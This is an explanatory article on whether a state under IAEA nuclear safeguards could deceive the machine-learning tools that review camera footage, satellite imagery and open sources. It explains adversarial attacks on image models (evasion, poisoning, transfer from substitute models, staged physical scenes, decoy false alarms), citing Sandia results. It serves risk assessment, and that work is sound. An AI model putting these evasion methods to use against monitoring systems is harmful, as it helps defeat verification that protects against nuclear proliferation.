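# Can an inspected state deceive machine-learning tools used in nuclear safeguards?

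## How do nuclear safeguards work, and where do learned models enter?

Nuclear safeguards are the technical and legal measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Most states accept them under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The inspected state, meaning the government together with the facility operators under its authority, supplies much of the evidence. It runs the plants, keeps the accounting records and gives inspectors access.

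The IAEA now uses machine learning to help its staff review that evidence. Software that sorts camera pictures or ranks documents saves time, but it also gives a dishonest state a new target for deception. How much this matters depends on where in the process the software is used and who controls its input data.

### What the IAEA verifies

Inspectors have to establish that a state has not removed declared nuclear material from peaceful use, which is called diversion, and that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state, but in practice it gives inspectors access mainly to declared facilities. An additional protocol requires the state to provide more information and allows inspectors to visit more places. In a statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the EU (2026) called additional protocols indispensable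 for assurance about undeclared material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the twelve months to June 2025, reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, 144 of them with additional protocols as well.

The IAEA draws what it calls the broader conclusion about a state when it finds that all declared material remained in peaceful use and sees no indication of anything undeclared. The United Arab Emirates has received it four years running, according to *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026), a dispatch from the Emirati news agency WAM.

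Safeguards use a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg. IAEA staff map the routes by which a given state could acquire weapons material and estimate whether each would take two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. They check short routes, and routes through sensitive material such as unirradiated plutonium, more often and more intensively. Staff set a performance target for detecting each step on a route, then choose inspections and other measures to meet it. The IAEA reports that by mid-2025 it had applied the current version of this method to 45 states. If a learned model takes over part of a measure, such as the review of camera footage, meeting the detection target depends partly on that model.

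### The channels of evidence, and who controls them

*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, sorts the IAEA's evidence by origin into information the state provides, information from the IAEA's own activities, and all other information relevant to safeguards. The state has the most influence over the first category and the least over the third, but it has some influence over all three.

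A declaration is a state's formal report on its nuclear material, facilities or activities. It may be an accounting report, a description of a plant's design or a list of research sites that the additional protocol requires. The state writes the whole declaration, but the IAEA controls how it is checked, comparing it with earlier declarations and independent evidence. Most declarations arrive through a secure web portal, which 127 states had joined by June 2025 and which logs each exchange. The IAEA cannot do without declarations. The IAEA (2026) told its Board that it had written to Iran in January 2026 that, without declarations, reports on the affected facilities and access to verify them, it could not conclude that no diversion had occurred. It also no longer draws any conclusion about thirteen states with little nuclear material that still operate under an old protocol suspending their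 duty to file an initial report.

Accounting turns declarations into arithmetic. At a plant that handles material in bulk, as powder, gas or solution, inspectors cannot simply count items. Over a set period they compute

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening inventory} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing inventory}$$

where MUF stands for material unaccounted for, the gap between what the books show and what measurement finds. Because every measurement carries error, MUF is almost never exactly zero even at an honest plant. The IAEA prepares such evaluations for every bulk-handling facility with an inventory or throughput above one significant quantity. The state supplies the book values, and the IAEA tests them statistically against its own measurements.

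Those measurements use either non-destructive assay, which measures radiation or heat from an item without opening it, or destructive analysis, which uses up a small sample in a laboratory. The IAEA takes the samples and runs its own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. It also relies on qualified laboratories in member states and checks their accuracy through comparison exercises. The inspected state controls the process being measured, including what flows through a pipe, when it flows, and what else is nearby. Some instruments belong to the IAEA alone, while others belong to the facility operator, who controls them and supplies what is called operator data. The IAEA also shares joint-use equipment with state or regional safeguards authorities. It acknowledges that such authorities supplied surveillance cameras and hardware for joint use during 2024–25 and helped to write software for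 reviewing data. Sharing is a sensible way to save resources, but it means that the inspected side sometimes knows the equipment very well.

Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If a sealed cask has not been opened and the footage has no gaps, inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. The IAEA owns and verifies the seals, and inspectors can check newer passive seals on site instead of sending them to Vienna. The agency can also authenticate its cameras' pictures by checking that they come from the right device and that nobody has altered them. But the operator controls the room, including its lighting, its clutter and everything that moves through the camera's view. The IAEA puts the availability of its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments above 99.9%, but this figure only reflects equipment failures, not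 whether anyone staged a scene in front of a working camera.

Environmental sampling gives the inspected state fewer opportunities to deceive. Inspectors wipe surfaces, and laboratories search the swipes for particles too small to see, which can reveal work the state never reported. The IAEA's Director General told the Board that samples had revealed man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran (Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad), which inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. The state can delay a visit and controls the site until inspectors arrive, but the IAEA controls the analysis once they have taken the samples.

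The IAEA does not need a state's permission to use satellite imagery. It buys images from commercial providers, picks them directly from online catalogues, and has added radar sensors and satellites that often return to the same place. Its analysts compare images from two dates to find new construction, which is called change detection. They also check declared site layouts and look for signs of operation, such as vapour from cooling towers. The inspected state chooses what to leave in the open and when, but it does not normally own the satellite. However, member states may also offer the IAEA their own imagery, and Parada and colleagues warn that a state could forge images to hide its own activities or incriminate a rival.

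The remaining information comes from open sources, such as scientific papers, news, trade databases, government records and social media. A state can influence what its own institutes publish and its ministries release, but it has much less influence over foreign journals or its suppliers' customs records. The IAEA chooses what to collect and has experts validate each item before it enters an evaluation.

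### The amount of material to review

Learned models appeal to the IAEA mostly because of the volume of its work. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the 2025 figures from a video the IAEA showed at its November symposium: nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and more than 24,000 verified seals. The number of in-field verifications has hardly changed from 2024, when the IAEA reported just over 3,000. The number of satellite images has grown quickly, from 556 in 2017 to 1,768 in 2023 by Parada and colleagues' count, and the 2025 figure is more than 50% higher than the 2023 one.

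The cameras produce the most material to review. If each recorded one picture every ten minutes, a rate chosen only for illustration, 1,400 cameras would produce about 200,000 pictures a day, nearly all of them showing a hall in which nothing of interest happens. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), its list of priorities for outside support, describes a growing workload and strained budgets. The agency therefore has an obvious reason to buy a tool that discards the uneventful pictures.

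### Learned models and their two kinds of error

A learned model is a program that engineers fit to example data instead of writing out its behaviour as rules. A rule might be "flag any picture in which more than a tenth of the pixels changed". To fit a learned model, engineers use thousands of pictures that people have labelled, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. For a camera in a reactor hall, these examples, called training data, might be several months of footage in which staff have marked every spent-fuel cask.

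Two types of model recur in safeguards. A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cask" or "no cask", or the stage of the fuel cycle that a scientific paper concerns. An anomaly detector learns from records of ordinary operation, such as a year of flow readings from a reprocessing plant, and flags data unlike them. It needs no examples of wrongdoing, which suits safeguards because confirmed diversions are too rare to serve as training data. The drawback is that it learns to treat whatever the operator was doing during the recorded period as ordinary.

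Both types of model can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the model flags innocent data, for example by identifying a cleaning cart as a cask. A missed detection occurs when the model fails to flag something it should have. The detection probability is the chance that a given violation raises an alarm. Usually the model produces a score, and someone sets the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

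The same trade-off already governs material accounting. Take a plant whose MUF has a standard error of 2 kg of plutonium. An alarm threshold of 3.3 kg would produce a false alarm in about 5% of honest accounting periods, and a loss of 8 kg would slip under it only about 1% of the time. Raise the standard error to 5 kg, as might happen at a much larger plant, and the threshold for the same false-alarm rate climbs to 8.2 kg. Now an 8 kg loss goes unnoticed about half the time. (The standard errors are invented; the arithmetic assumes normally distributed errors.)

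With cameras, false alarms are a staffing problem. If a model wrongly flags 1% of the 200,000 daily pictures in the earlier illustration, people must look at 2,000 pictures every day. The risk of missed detections is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the misses share a cause. Suppose a cask takes an hour to cross the view, and so appears in six pictures, and the model overlooks a cask in one picture out of ten. If those misses were independent, the chance of missing it in all six would be one in a million. But they may share a cause, such as a failing lamp or an obstructed view, and then the chance could be close to one in ten. A state that wanted to hide the cask would look for a shared cause, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model would detect deliberate concealment. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a learned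 model err, concerns how easily an attacker can find such a cause.

### Which tools the IAEA uses

Surveillance review has the clearest public record. By June 2025 the IAEA had authorised deep learning, which uses models with many layers of adjustable numbers, to analyse camera images at seven facilities in Canada, and had validated it for one in Japan. The agency had built the technique into its new review software and says it has substantially cut the time inspectors spend on footage. A tool for training more object detectors, supported by the European Commission, was due to be added to the same software. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a research toolkit that goes further, using models that relate pictures to text so that a reviewer can search footage by typing a description. The researchers tried it on images from a training exercise, processing them overnight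 and showing participants the results on the last day. Participants liked the text search, which is encouraging for usability but does not show how often the toolkit misses something.

The IAEA collects open-source information with OSIS, a system that crawls the web and presents items to analysts for review and tagging. Parada and colleagues describe prototypes that rank new documents by predicted relevance and classify them by fuel-cycle stage. The 2025 status report mentions progress in using machine learning to collect and process information, and efficiency gains from tools that help analysts set priorities. It is unclear whether the OSIS prototypes went into service.

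The status of machine learning for satellite imagery is even less clear, but "on trial" seems the fairest description. Parada and colleagues write that machine learning helps the IAEA process images, but they also list this task among achievable near-term uses and point to a shortage of labelled images. The status report describes new sources of imagery but doesn't mention using learned models to analyse it. Participants in an IAEA workshop in January 2025 recommended that the agency develop internal benchmarks for models that analyse satellite images.

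The IAEA has introduced a chatbot that runs offline on the agency's own computers and uses a large language model (a model trained on text to produce text). Its stated purpose is administrative support, which is very different from advising an inspector inside a plant. Parada and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches passages from a document library and the language model uses them to write its answer.

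In the table, "routine use" means the IAEA has introduced or authorised a tool for its own work. "On trial" covers prototypes and validation, and "research only" covers proposals and experiments outside operations.

| Channel | Tool | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | "Intelligent document processing" of paper declarations, to reduce manual data entry | Routine use | IAEA, 2025 status report |
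| Measurements | Computer vision to help a robot that checks spent fuel in ponds steer itself | On trial; the robot itself has authorisation | IAEA, 2025 status report |
| Measurements | Learned models that combine data from several sensors | Research only | Idea from the January 2025 workshop |
| Cameras | Deep-learning review of surveillance images | Routine use at seven facilities in Canada; on trial at one in Japan | IAEA, 2025 status report |
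| Cameras | Search of footage by text description | Research only | Puyleart and colleagues |
| Seals | No learned tool reported | – | – |
| Environmental samples | No learned tool reported | – | – |
| Satellite imagery | Learned change and object detection | On trial; extent unclear | Parada and colleagues; January 2025 workshop |
| Open sources | Help with finding and prioritising items | Routine use | IAEA, 2025 status report; January 2025 workshop |
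| Open sources | Relevance ranking and fuel-cycle classifier in OSIS | On trial (prototypes) | Parada and colleagues |
| Office work | Offline chatbot | Routine use | IAEA, 2025 status report |
| Analysis of documents | Retrieval-augmented generation over the open-source library | Research only | Parada and colleagues |

The facility counts date from June 2025 and may well have risen since. The IAEA's plans of January 2026 include an initiative named SGAi to identify uses for AI and deploy it under suitable policies and governance. They also list analytical tools with machine learning among 17 top-priority capabilities for which the agency needs outside help. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* (2026) for the November symposium listed the deployment of AI and the oversight of AI tools over their working life as separate topics. The agency clearly intends to expand its use of AI, but none of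 these documents shows that the number of facilities has risen.

The gaps in the IAEA's announcement of the Canadian authorisations matter more for the question of deception. The agency gave no rate of missed detections or false alarms. It also did not say whether inspectors still check a sample of the pictures the model passes over, or whether anyone tested the model against an operator trying to fool it. There may be good reasons for leaving this out, since publishing a detector's weak points would help anyone trying to evade it. But without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether the system was well tested.

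### What the IAEA leaves to people

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (STR-406, 2025) is the fullest public statement about the limits of these tools. It summarises the January 2025 workshop, where thirty outside experts met with IAEA staff in Vienna for three days. It reports that AI has already improved open-source work and surveillance review, but says that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". It also calls for human control of safeguards processes and their findings, rigorous validation where a model's reasoning is opaque, and quality checks on outputs throughout a tool's life.

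"Cannot" here could describe what the technology is able to do or what the IAEA will permit, and the surrounding text supports either reading. The document is a workshop summary with no binding force, though the IAEA expects it to inform internal policies and guidelines. Still, the position fits the tools now in use, all of which sort or retrieve material for a person who then decides.

Having a person draw the final conclusion offers only partial protection, however. An inspector can judge every flagged picture correctly and still sign a wrong conclusion if the model failed to flag the one picture with the cask in it. For a state with something to hide, the model's sorting may therefore be a better target than the inspector's judgement. The risks listed in the workshop summary include biased training data, plausible falsehoods from language models, deepfakes and data manipulation by intruders,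 but not the possibility that an inspected state arranges a real scene in front of an untampered camera so that the model fails to flag it.

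## What has adversarial machine learning shown, and does an inspected state fit its assumptions?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers make learned models fail and how defenders can stop them. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a change too small for a person to notice can reverse a model's answer. In many of these demonstrations, however, the attacker had powers that few real attackers have, such as a full copy of the model and the freedom to edit every pixel of its input. An inspected state has some of these powers but not others, so the results apply only partly to safeguards.

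### Why a small change can flip an answer

Suppose a simple model decides whether a picture shows a spent-fuel cask. The picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each pixel's brightness by that pixel's weight, a fixed number that is either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "cask".

An attacker who wants a lower score darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range, and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1.0. A picture that scored 0.6, well within the range for a cask, now scores −0.4, though a person would see the same picture.

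The changes add up because the direction of each one is chosen to move the score the same way. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundred times less. Camera noise also pushes pixels in unrelated directions, so ordinary testing tends to miss the weakness. A model can perform very well on thousands of noisy pictures and still fail on one that somebody has altered deliberately.

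Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general version of this arithmetic, in which the score moves by the size of the change to each input, times the average size of a weight, times the number of inputs. They tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting the pixels by a quarter of the brightness range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see a shift of that size but can still read the digits easily. They also changed how GoogLeNet, a much larger network for classifying photographs, classified a picture by shifting its pixels by about the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

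It is less clear whether the same arithmetic explains the failures of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that it does, because engineers build these networks to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found strongly non-linear behaviour even close to an input, with more of it in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Models may also fail because they rely on patterns that predict the right label in the training data but mean nothing to a person. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey of attacks on camera systems, researchers have not reached a consensus. The linear example proves that tiny changes can add up, but it may not fully explain how a camera-review model behaves.

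Whatever the cause, researchers pose the attacker's problem in roughly the same way:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\delta$ is the change, $f$ is the model's output, and $\lVert \delta \rVert$ measures the size of the change. The attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the output. A researcher editing an image file would naturally measure size in brightness steps. In a reactor hall, nobody can adjust pixels one at a time, so a "small" change is one that costs little and that an inspector would not find odd.

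### What attackers try to achieve

*A Brief Survey of Adversarial Concerns in Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2018) sorts attacks by whether they aim to subvert, evade or reveal a model. An attacker subverts a model by tampering with the data it learns from, which is called poisoning. To evade a model, the attacker alters the input to the finished model so that the model gives the wrong answer. To reveal a model, the attacker extracts something its owner wanted to keep private, such as the training pictures or a working copy of the model. A later version of the list, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2023), adds the use of machine learning as a weapon, for example to make deepfakes, and a catch-all for new cases.

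The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a more detailed scheme. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), starts with the attacker's intended harm. An integrity violation makes the model give answers that suit the attacker. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. A privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its data. For systems that generate text or images, the scheme adds misuse, in which someone gets around the developer's limits on the system.

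The categories in the two schemes do not match one to one. Evasion is always an integrity violation in NIST's terms, but poisoning can violate either integrity or availability, since corrupted training data may give the model one blind spot that suits the attacker or make it too inaccurate to use. Revealing a model can also help an attacker evade it, because the attacker can test evasion attempts privately on a copy.

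*Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2017) describes an experiment that shows how poisoning can escape notice. A model learned from 500 labelled examples to sort inspected products into "pass" and "fail". When the attacker flipped labels at random, nearly 200 had to be wrong before accuracy on new products noticeably fell. When the attacker instead flipped the labels of whole groups of similar examples, 100 flipped labels cut accuracy on new products to about 60%. The usual check on the training data still indicated about 90%, because it used the same corrupted examples.

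An inspected state would find it hard to copy this attack exactly, because IAEA staff label the agency's training pictures. But the state decides what happens in front of the cameras while staff collect those pictures. An anomaly detector is more vulnerable, because nobody labels its examples one by one and the operator's conduct determines what counts as normal.

### What the attacker needs to know

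In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design, parameters and training data. Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of any defences in this definition, which makes the white-box case a useful worst-case test. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Most real attackers would fall between the two, in what researchers call grey-box cases.

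Black-box attackers differ in how much they learn from each answer. Some systems return a confidence score for every possible label, so an attacker can tell whether a small change helped or hurt. Others return only the most likely label, but an attacker can still search for the point at which the label changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to succeed. That is few for an online service that answers in a fraction of a second.

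An attacker who cannot query the target can still train a substitute model for the same task, find inputs that fool the substitute, and use them on the target. This often works, and researchers say that such attacks transfer. They probably transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories, so an input that crosses a boundary in one model often crosses it in another. How well an attack transfers also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is.

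Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of inside knowledge in a RAND study for the US Department of Defense. They trained a network on a public set of small photographs in ten categories, where it reached 73% accuracy, and then attacked it under five assumptions about what the attacker knew:

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
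|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The training data, but the wrong design | 16% |
| The design, but only its own training data | 15% |
| Only its own training data and the wrong design | 18% |

Guessing among ten categories would give about 10% accuracy, so even the least informed attacker made the model nearly useless. When the researchers also blurred the attacker's training pictures to mimic a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. The result suggests that keeping a model secret may alone give limited protection.

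However, this network was small and not very accurate to begin with, and the attacker could change every pixel. Transfer was weaker in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. Examples that they built directly against a digit-reading network fooled it 89.4% of the time, but examples built against a larger version, which they had trained to resist attack, fooled the original only 40.9% of the time. A state that prepared its deception on a substitute could therefore reasonably hope to succeed, but it could not know its odds in advance.

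An inspected state could probably build a good substitute for the IAEA's model. It can photograph its own reactor hall from nearly the same angle as the IAEA's camera, with the same casks and cranes in view. If the IAEA had adapted a publicly available model, as developers often do, the state could start from that model too. It would still have to guess how the agency trained and configured its version.

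### Testing the inspected state against the assumptions

Research on attacks is hard to apply without a description of the attacker. Kegelmeyer asks for at least the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy, and calls most early work on evasion "unrealistic" on these grounds. That work typically assumed an attacker who knew every internal parameter and could change any pixel by any amount, provided that people did not notice. *Evasion Attacks* (Farrell, 2023), a Sandia briefing for the US Department of Homeland Security, sets out more modest conditions. A model must exist and stay fixed, the attacker must have a way to get data into it, and the attack must not raise an alarm.

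NIST's scheme names six capabilities that an attacker might use. An inspected state holds them very unevenly:

| Capability | Position of the inspected state |
|---|---|
| Change what the finished model receives | Strong in the physical world; weak once an authenticated instrument has recorded the data |
| Change the training data | Partial: it controls what happens at its own facilities, but not elsewhere |
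| Choose the training labels | Weak where IAEA staff label the data; stronger where a period of operation counts as normal |
| Change the model's internal numbers | Only through a cyber intrusion or a dishonest insider or supplier |
| Change the source code | The same, although some states help to write review software |
| Submit inputs and read the answers | Very weak on the IAEA's own system |

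The assumption that there is a model to attack is easily met. The IAEA has announced that it uses deep learning on camera pictures, though a particular state may not know whether the tool covers its own plant. The model probably also stays fixed for long periods, because the agency validates software before authorising it. A government can spend years preparing to attack such a model and can pay specialists to do so, while most criminals who attack commercial systems lack both the patience and the budget.

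A facility operator has a different kind of access from the attacker in most experiments. An attacker who edits image files has to get between the camera and the model and defeat the authentication. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with this much access to a network could do worse things than fool a classifier. A facility operator can rearrange the room instead of editing files, and the camera will authenticate the resulting image as genuine.

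Physical attacks are usually much harder than digital ones. When Zhang and colleagues attacked three object detectors digitally, detection rates fell almost to zero. They then fixed printed patterns to a jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. The attacker could not choose the camera's height or angle. An operator can learn exactly what a camera fixed to the wall of its own building covers, which removes one of the main practical obstacles to a physical attack, though this advantage is much smaller against a satellite.

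Published research helps the state as well. In *Deep Deception* (2022), Farley, Gastelum and Shead showed that a nearly imperceptible change to an image could make a safeguards model misidentify a cooling tower. Later work at Sandia National Laboratories achieved a 100% success rate on a set of safeguards-related images. Both were digital attacks, and the researchers published them partly to warn the IAEA, but a state can read the research too. The state may also know the installed equipment from joint use or from helping to develop it, and its engineers work beside that equipment every day.

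The state's greatest weakness is its lack of feedback. An attacker on the internet can submit an input, read the model's answer and try again, but a state that stages a scene usually hears nothing. The silence may mean that the model did not flag the image, that a person reviewed it and saw no problem, or that inspectors noticed something and are checking other evidence before they raise it. If a state got one clear answer a month, 1,000 queries would take about 83 years.

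However, the operator does get some feedback. When inspectors find a significant inconsistency, they normally first ask the state to explain it, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). They may then request more information or repeat their measurements. If they ask about a particular afternoon, the operator learns that something stood out then. The operator might even learn from innocent events by noting which ones led to questions. The IAEA has to be able to ask questions, but it can avoid revealing whether a model, a person or another instrument prompted them.

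A state without a copy of the real system can build a replica of the scene and rehearse with substitutes for the IAEA's model, but its first full test on the model itself is also the real attempt. That attempt has to work in every picture that matters. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attack which succeeded in 99% of video frames would still let a detector identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. Slow cameras make the attack easier because they take fewer pictures. In the earlier illustration, a cask appears in only six pictures, so an attack with a 99% success rate in each would fool the model in all six about 94% of the time, if the failures were independent.

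Fooling one model would rarely be enough. Removing nuclear material may break a seal, alter a radiation reading and leave a gap in the accounts, so a false record has to agree with several others that are false or incomplete. A comparable difficulty arises in computer security, where the parts of a data record depend on one another. Vassilev and colleagues note that attack methods from image research, applied directly to such data, produce records that could not occur in practice. Nuclear measurements also obey physical constraints, since material that leaves one tank must turn up in another tank, in a product or in waste. *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing* studied how hard it would be to falsify operator data undetected when some instruments are authenticated.

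However, the consistency requirement constrains a state only to the extent that the channels are independent. If the operator supplies three of the four records, keeping them consistent mostly takes bookkeeping. *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams* describes a related danger, in which someone intercepts and alters the sensor data that a learned model uses for triage, allowing a non-compliant state to hide a diversion.

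Getting caught would have far worse consequences for a state than for most attackers. Farrell treats an evasion attack as over once it is discovered, but for a state discovery could start a crisis, because the IAEA's Board of Governors can report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Evidence of deliberate deception would also make the state's other declarations harder to believe. A printed pattern computed to confuse a cask detector would be such evidence because, unlike a badly parked cart, it has no innocent explanation. The risk of discovery may also last for years. If the IAEA keeps its footage, it can later run a better model on it, and the state cannot test its deception against a model that does not yet exist.

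This probably pushes a state towards methods that are simple and easy to deny. Real attackers already favour simple methods, though for more ordinary reasons. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change. Kegelmeyer and the RAND researchers both point out that an attack on a learned system may not need adversarial machine learning.

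The comparison with ordinary criminals has limits, because a fraudster can make thousands of crude attempts and profit from the few that work, while a state may get only one. That gives the state a strong reason to do the calculations beforehand. Perhaps the most credible attacker uses sophisticated models in private to choose among arrangements that look normal. Most published experiments measure unusual patterns or invisible pixel changes, so they do not test that kind of attacker.

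### Hiding a violation and causing false alarms

So far the state's goal has been to hide something. The RAND study calls this stealth and contrasts it with decoys, which overwhelm the people who check the model's alarms by making it flag harmless things. Kegelmeyer writes in his 2017 article that an attacker may also try to make a useful model look so poor that the defender decides not to deploy it or wastes time trying to improve it.

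Suppose a plant has ten cameras that each record one picture every ten minutes, for a total of 1,440 pictures a day. If the model flags 1% of them, a reviewer has about 14 to check. If the operator starts moving large cask-shaped containers through the hall for plausible reasons, and the share rises to 20%, the reviewer has 288. The IAEA could assign more reviewers, or it could raise the alarm threshold and accept more missed casks, in which case the false alarms would have made a later diversion easier to hide.

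Causing false alarms is much easier for the state than concealment. The state needs no detailed knowledge of the model, the containers can be exactly what the operator says they are, and an inspector who investigates will find nothing wrong. The state also gets better feedback, because inspectors tend to ask questions after a false alarm but not after successful concealment. If the tool became known for errors, the state could also cite them to dispute a true alarm.

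False alarms also have drawbacks for the state. Repeated anomalies may bring more inspectors, and a fresh count of the inventory can require the operator to shut down a process line. The IAEA may also ask why one plant produces so many more alarms than similar plants elsewhere. It is hard to tell from existing experiments how these drawbacks compare with the benefits. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, and the Sandia image tests measured whether a model gave the wrong label, not how a team of reviewers would respond to weeks of harmless alarms.

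## Can camera surveillance at a facility be made to mislead a learned reviewer?

The IAEA already runs learned models on surveillance pictures. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States have altered image files so that a learned model failed to recognise uranium cylinders that a person could still see plainly. An inspected state would find it hard to alter the files once an authenticated camera has recorded them. It could try to get the same result by changing the room, but there is much less public evidence on whether that would work.

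### What a reviewer looks for

The IAEA points its cameras at places where operators store or move nuclear material. A reviewer looks through the images for movements and checks that they match what the operator declared. At an enrichment plant, the reviewer watches for items such as cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that the plant enriches.

A learned model can shorten this work by marking every picture that seems to contain a known item, such as a cylinder. Alternatively, an anomaly detector can flag unusual stretches of video. Shoman (2024), in *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL*, describes one that Sandia developed and passed on to the IAEA, but it is unclear whether the IAEA put it into service.

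The choice of model changes what a deceiver has to do. If a cylinder detector fails to recognise a disguised cylinder, an anomaly detector may still flag the unusual vehicle carrying it. But an anomaly detector could fail to flag an undeclared movement that looked like many declared ones, while a cylinder detector would flag it for a person to compare with the declaration. Running both would make deception harder, but would also give reviewers more false alarms to check.

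### A public substitute for confidential footage

The IAEA keeps safeguards data confidential, so most researchers cannot experiment on it. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* (Gastelum, Shead and Marshall) describes a public substitute called Limbo. It contains one million computer-generated images and hundreds of real photographs for testing. Its main subjects are two families of uranium hexafluoride container. The 30B is a 30-inch cylinder for transporting uranium enriched up to 5%, and the 48-inch types hold natural or depleted uranium.

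To make the images, the researchers built three-dimensional models of the containers and placed them in photographed or synthetic surroundings. They varied the lighting, the camera position, and the number and condition of the containers, from new to rusty. The rendering software recorded exactly where every container was, so nobody had to label the images by hand. Many scenes include what the researchers call distractors, such as propane tanks, beer kegs and drums, which a machine-learning model might mistake for the containers.

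Adversarial images were part of the Limbo project's plan from early on, according to *A Large Safeguards-informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset For Computer Vision Research And Development*. The project's website now offers a set made by a third party. According to its *Adversarial Images* page, the download includes the training data and the model that the images fool, so anyone can study the attack or test a defence against it.

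Before turning to attacks, it helps to know how well such models do when nobody is trying to fool them. Gastelum and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged images that really contain the container, and recall, the share of images containing it that the model flags. Recall is the more important figure for detecting a diversion. They trained ten copies of a standard image classifier for each test and averaged the results:

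| Training images without the container | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified; container was a 48-inch type | Computer-generated images | above 0.87 | above 0.85 |
| Empty backgrounds; container was a 30B | Real photographs | about 0.28 | about 0.50 |
| Distractors; container was a 30B | Real photographs | about 0.58 | about 0.35 |

In the last test, the models missed about 65 of every 100 real photographs that contained a 30B, with no attacker involved. This figure does not estimate how well the IAEA's tool performs, because the researchers were checking their images and did not tune the models for the best result. A different design, the object detector, had significantly higher recall, and the IAEA can also train on footage from the hall it monitors. But the experiment shows how far performance can fall when a model is used on a different set of pictures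 from the one it was trained on, even when people easily recognise the cylinders in both. The researchers concluded that the models were relying on features that people ignore, which are the kind an attacker looks for.

An operator might also use decoys, harmless objects meant to cause false alarms. In the table, models trained on distractors mistook fewer of them for cylinders but also missed more real cylinders. If an operator kept moving cylinder-like containers through a hall and the IAEA retrained its model to ignore them, that model might also miss more real cylinders. Part of the drop in recall may come from the alarm threshold, which the researchers kept at 0.5 throughout.

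### The Sandia attacks

In Sandia's cooling-tower demonstration of March 2022, Farley and colleagues hid a tower from the model and also made it detect one in a picture it had previously classified as having no tower. An attacker could in principle use the technique to hide something or to cause a false alarm.

Farley and Katinas carried out the more relevant test, which Sandia published in October 2023. They used Limbo images of cylinders in various orientations among distractors, and a model that was highly accurate on unaltered images. Their attack was the same as in the cooling-tower demonstration, a white-box method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017.

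They altered a subset of the images in ways people could not see, and the model misclassified every altered image. The attack also worked on images with more than one targeted object, which matters because a cylinder store rarely contains just one cylinder.

The 100% figure is less decisive than it sounds. Carlini and Wagner's method keeps searching until it finds a change that works, so a very high success rate is normal against a model without defences. It is more informative that the changes were too small to see. A perfect score is also weak evidence against rare failures unless the sample is large. For example, 100 successes in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

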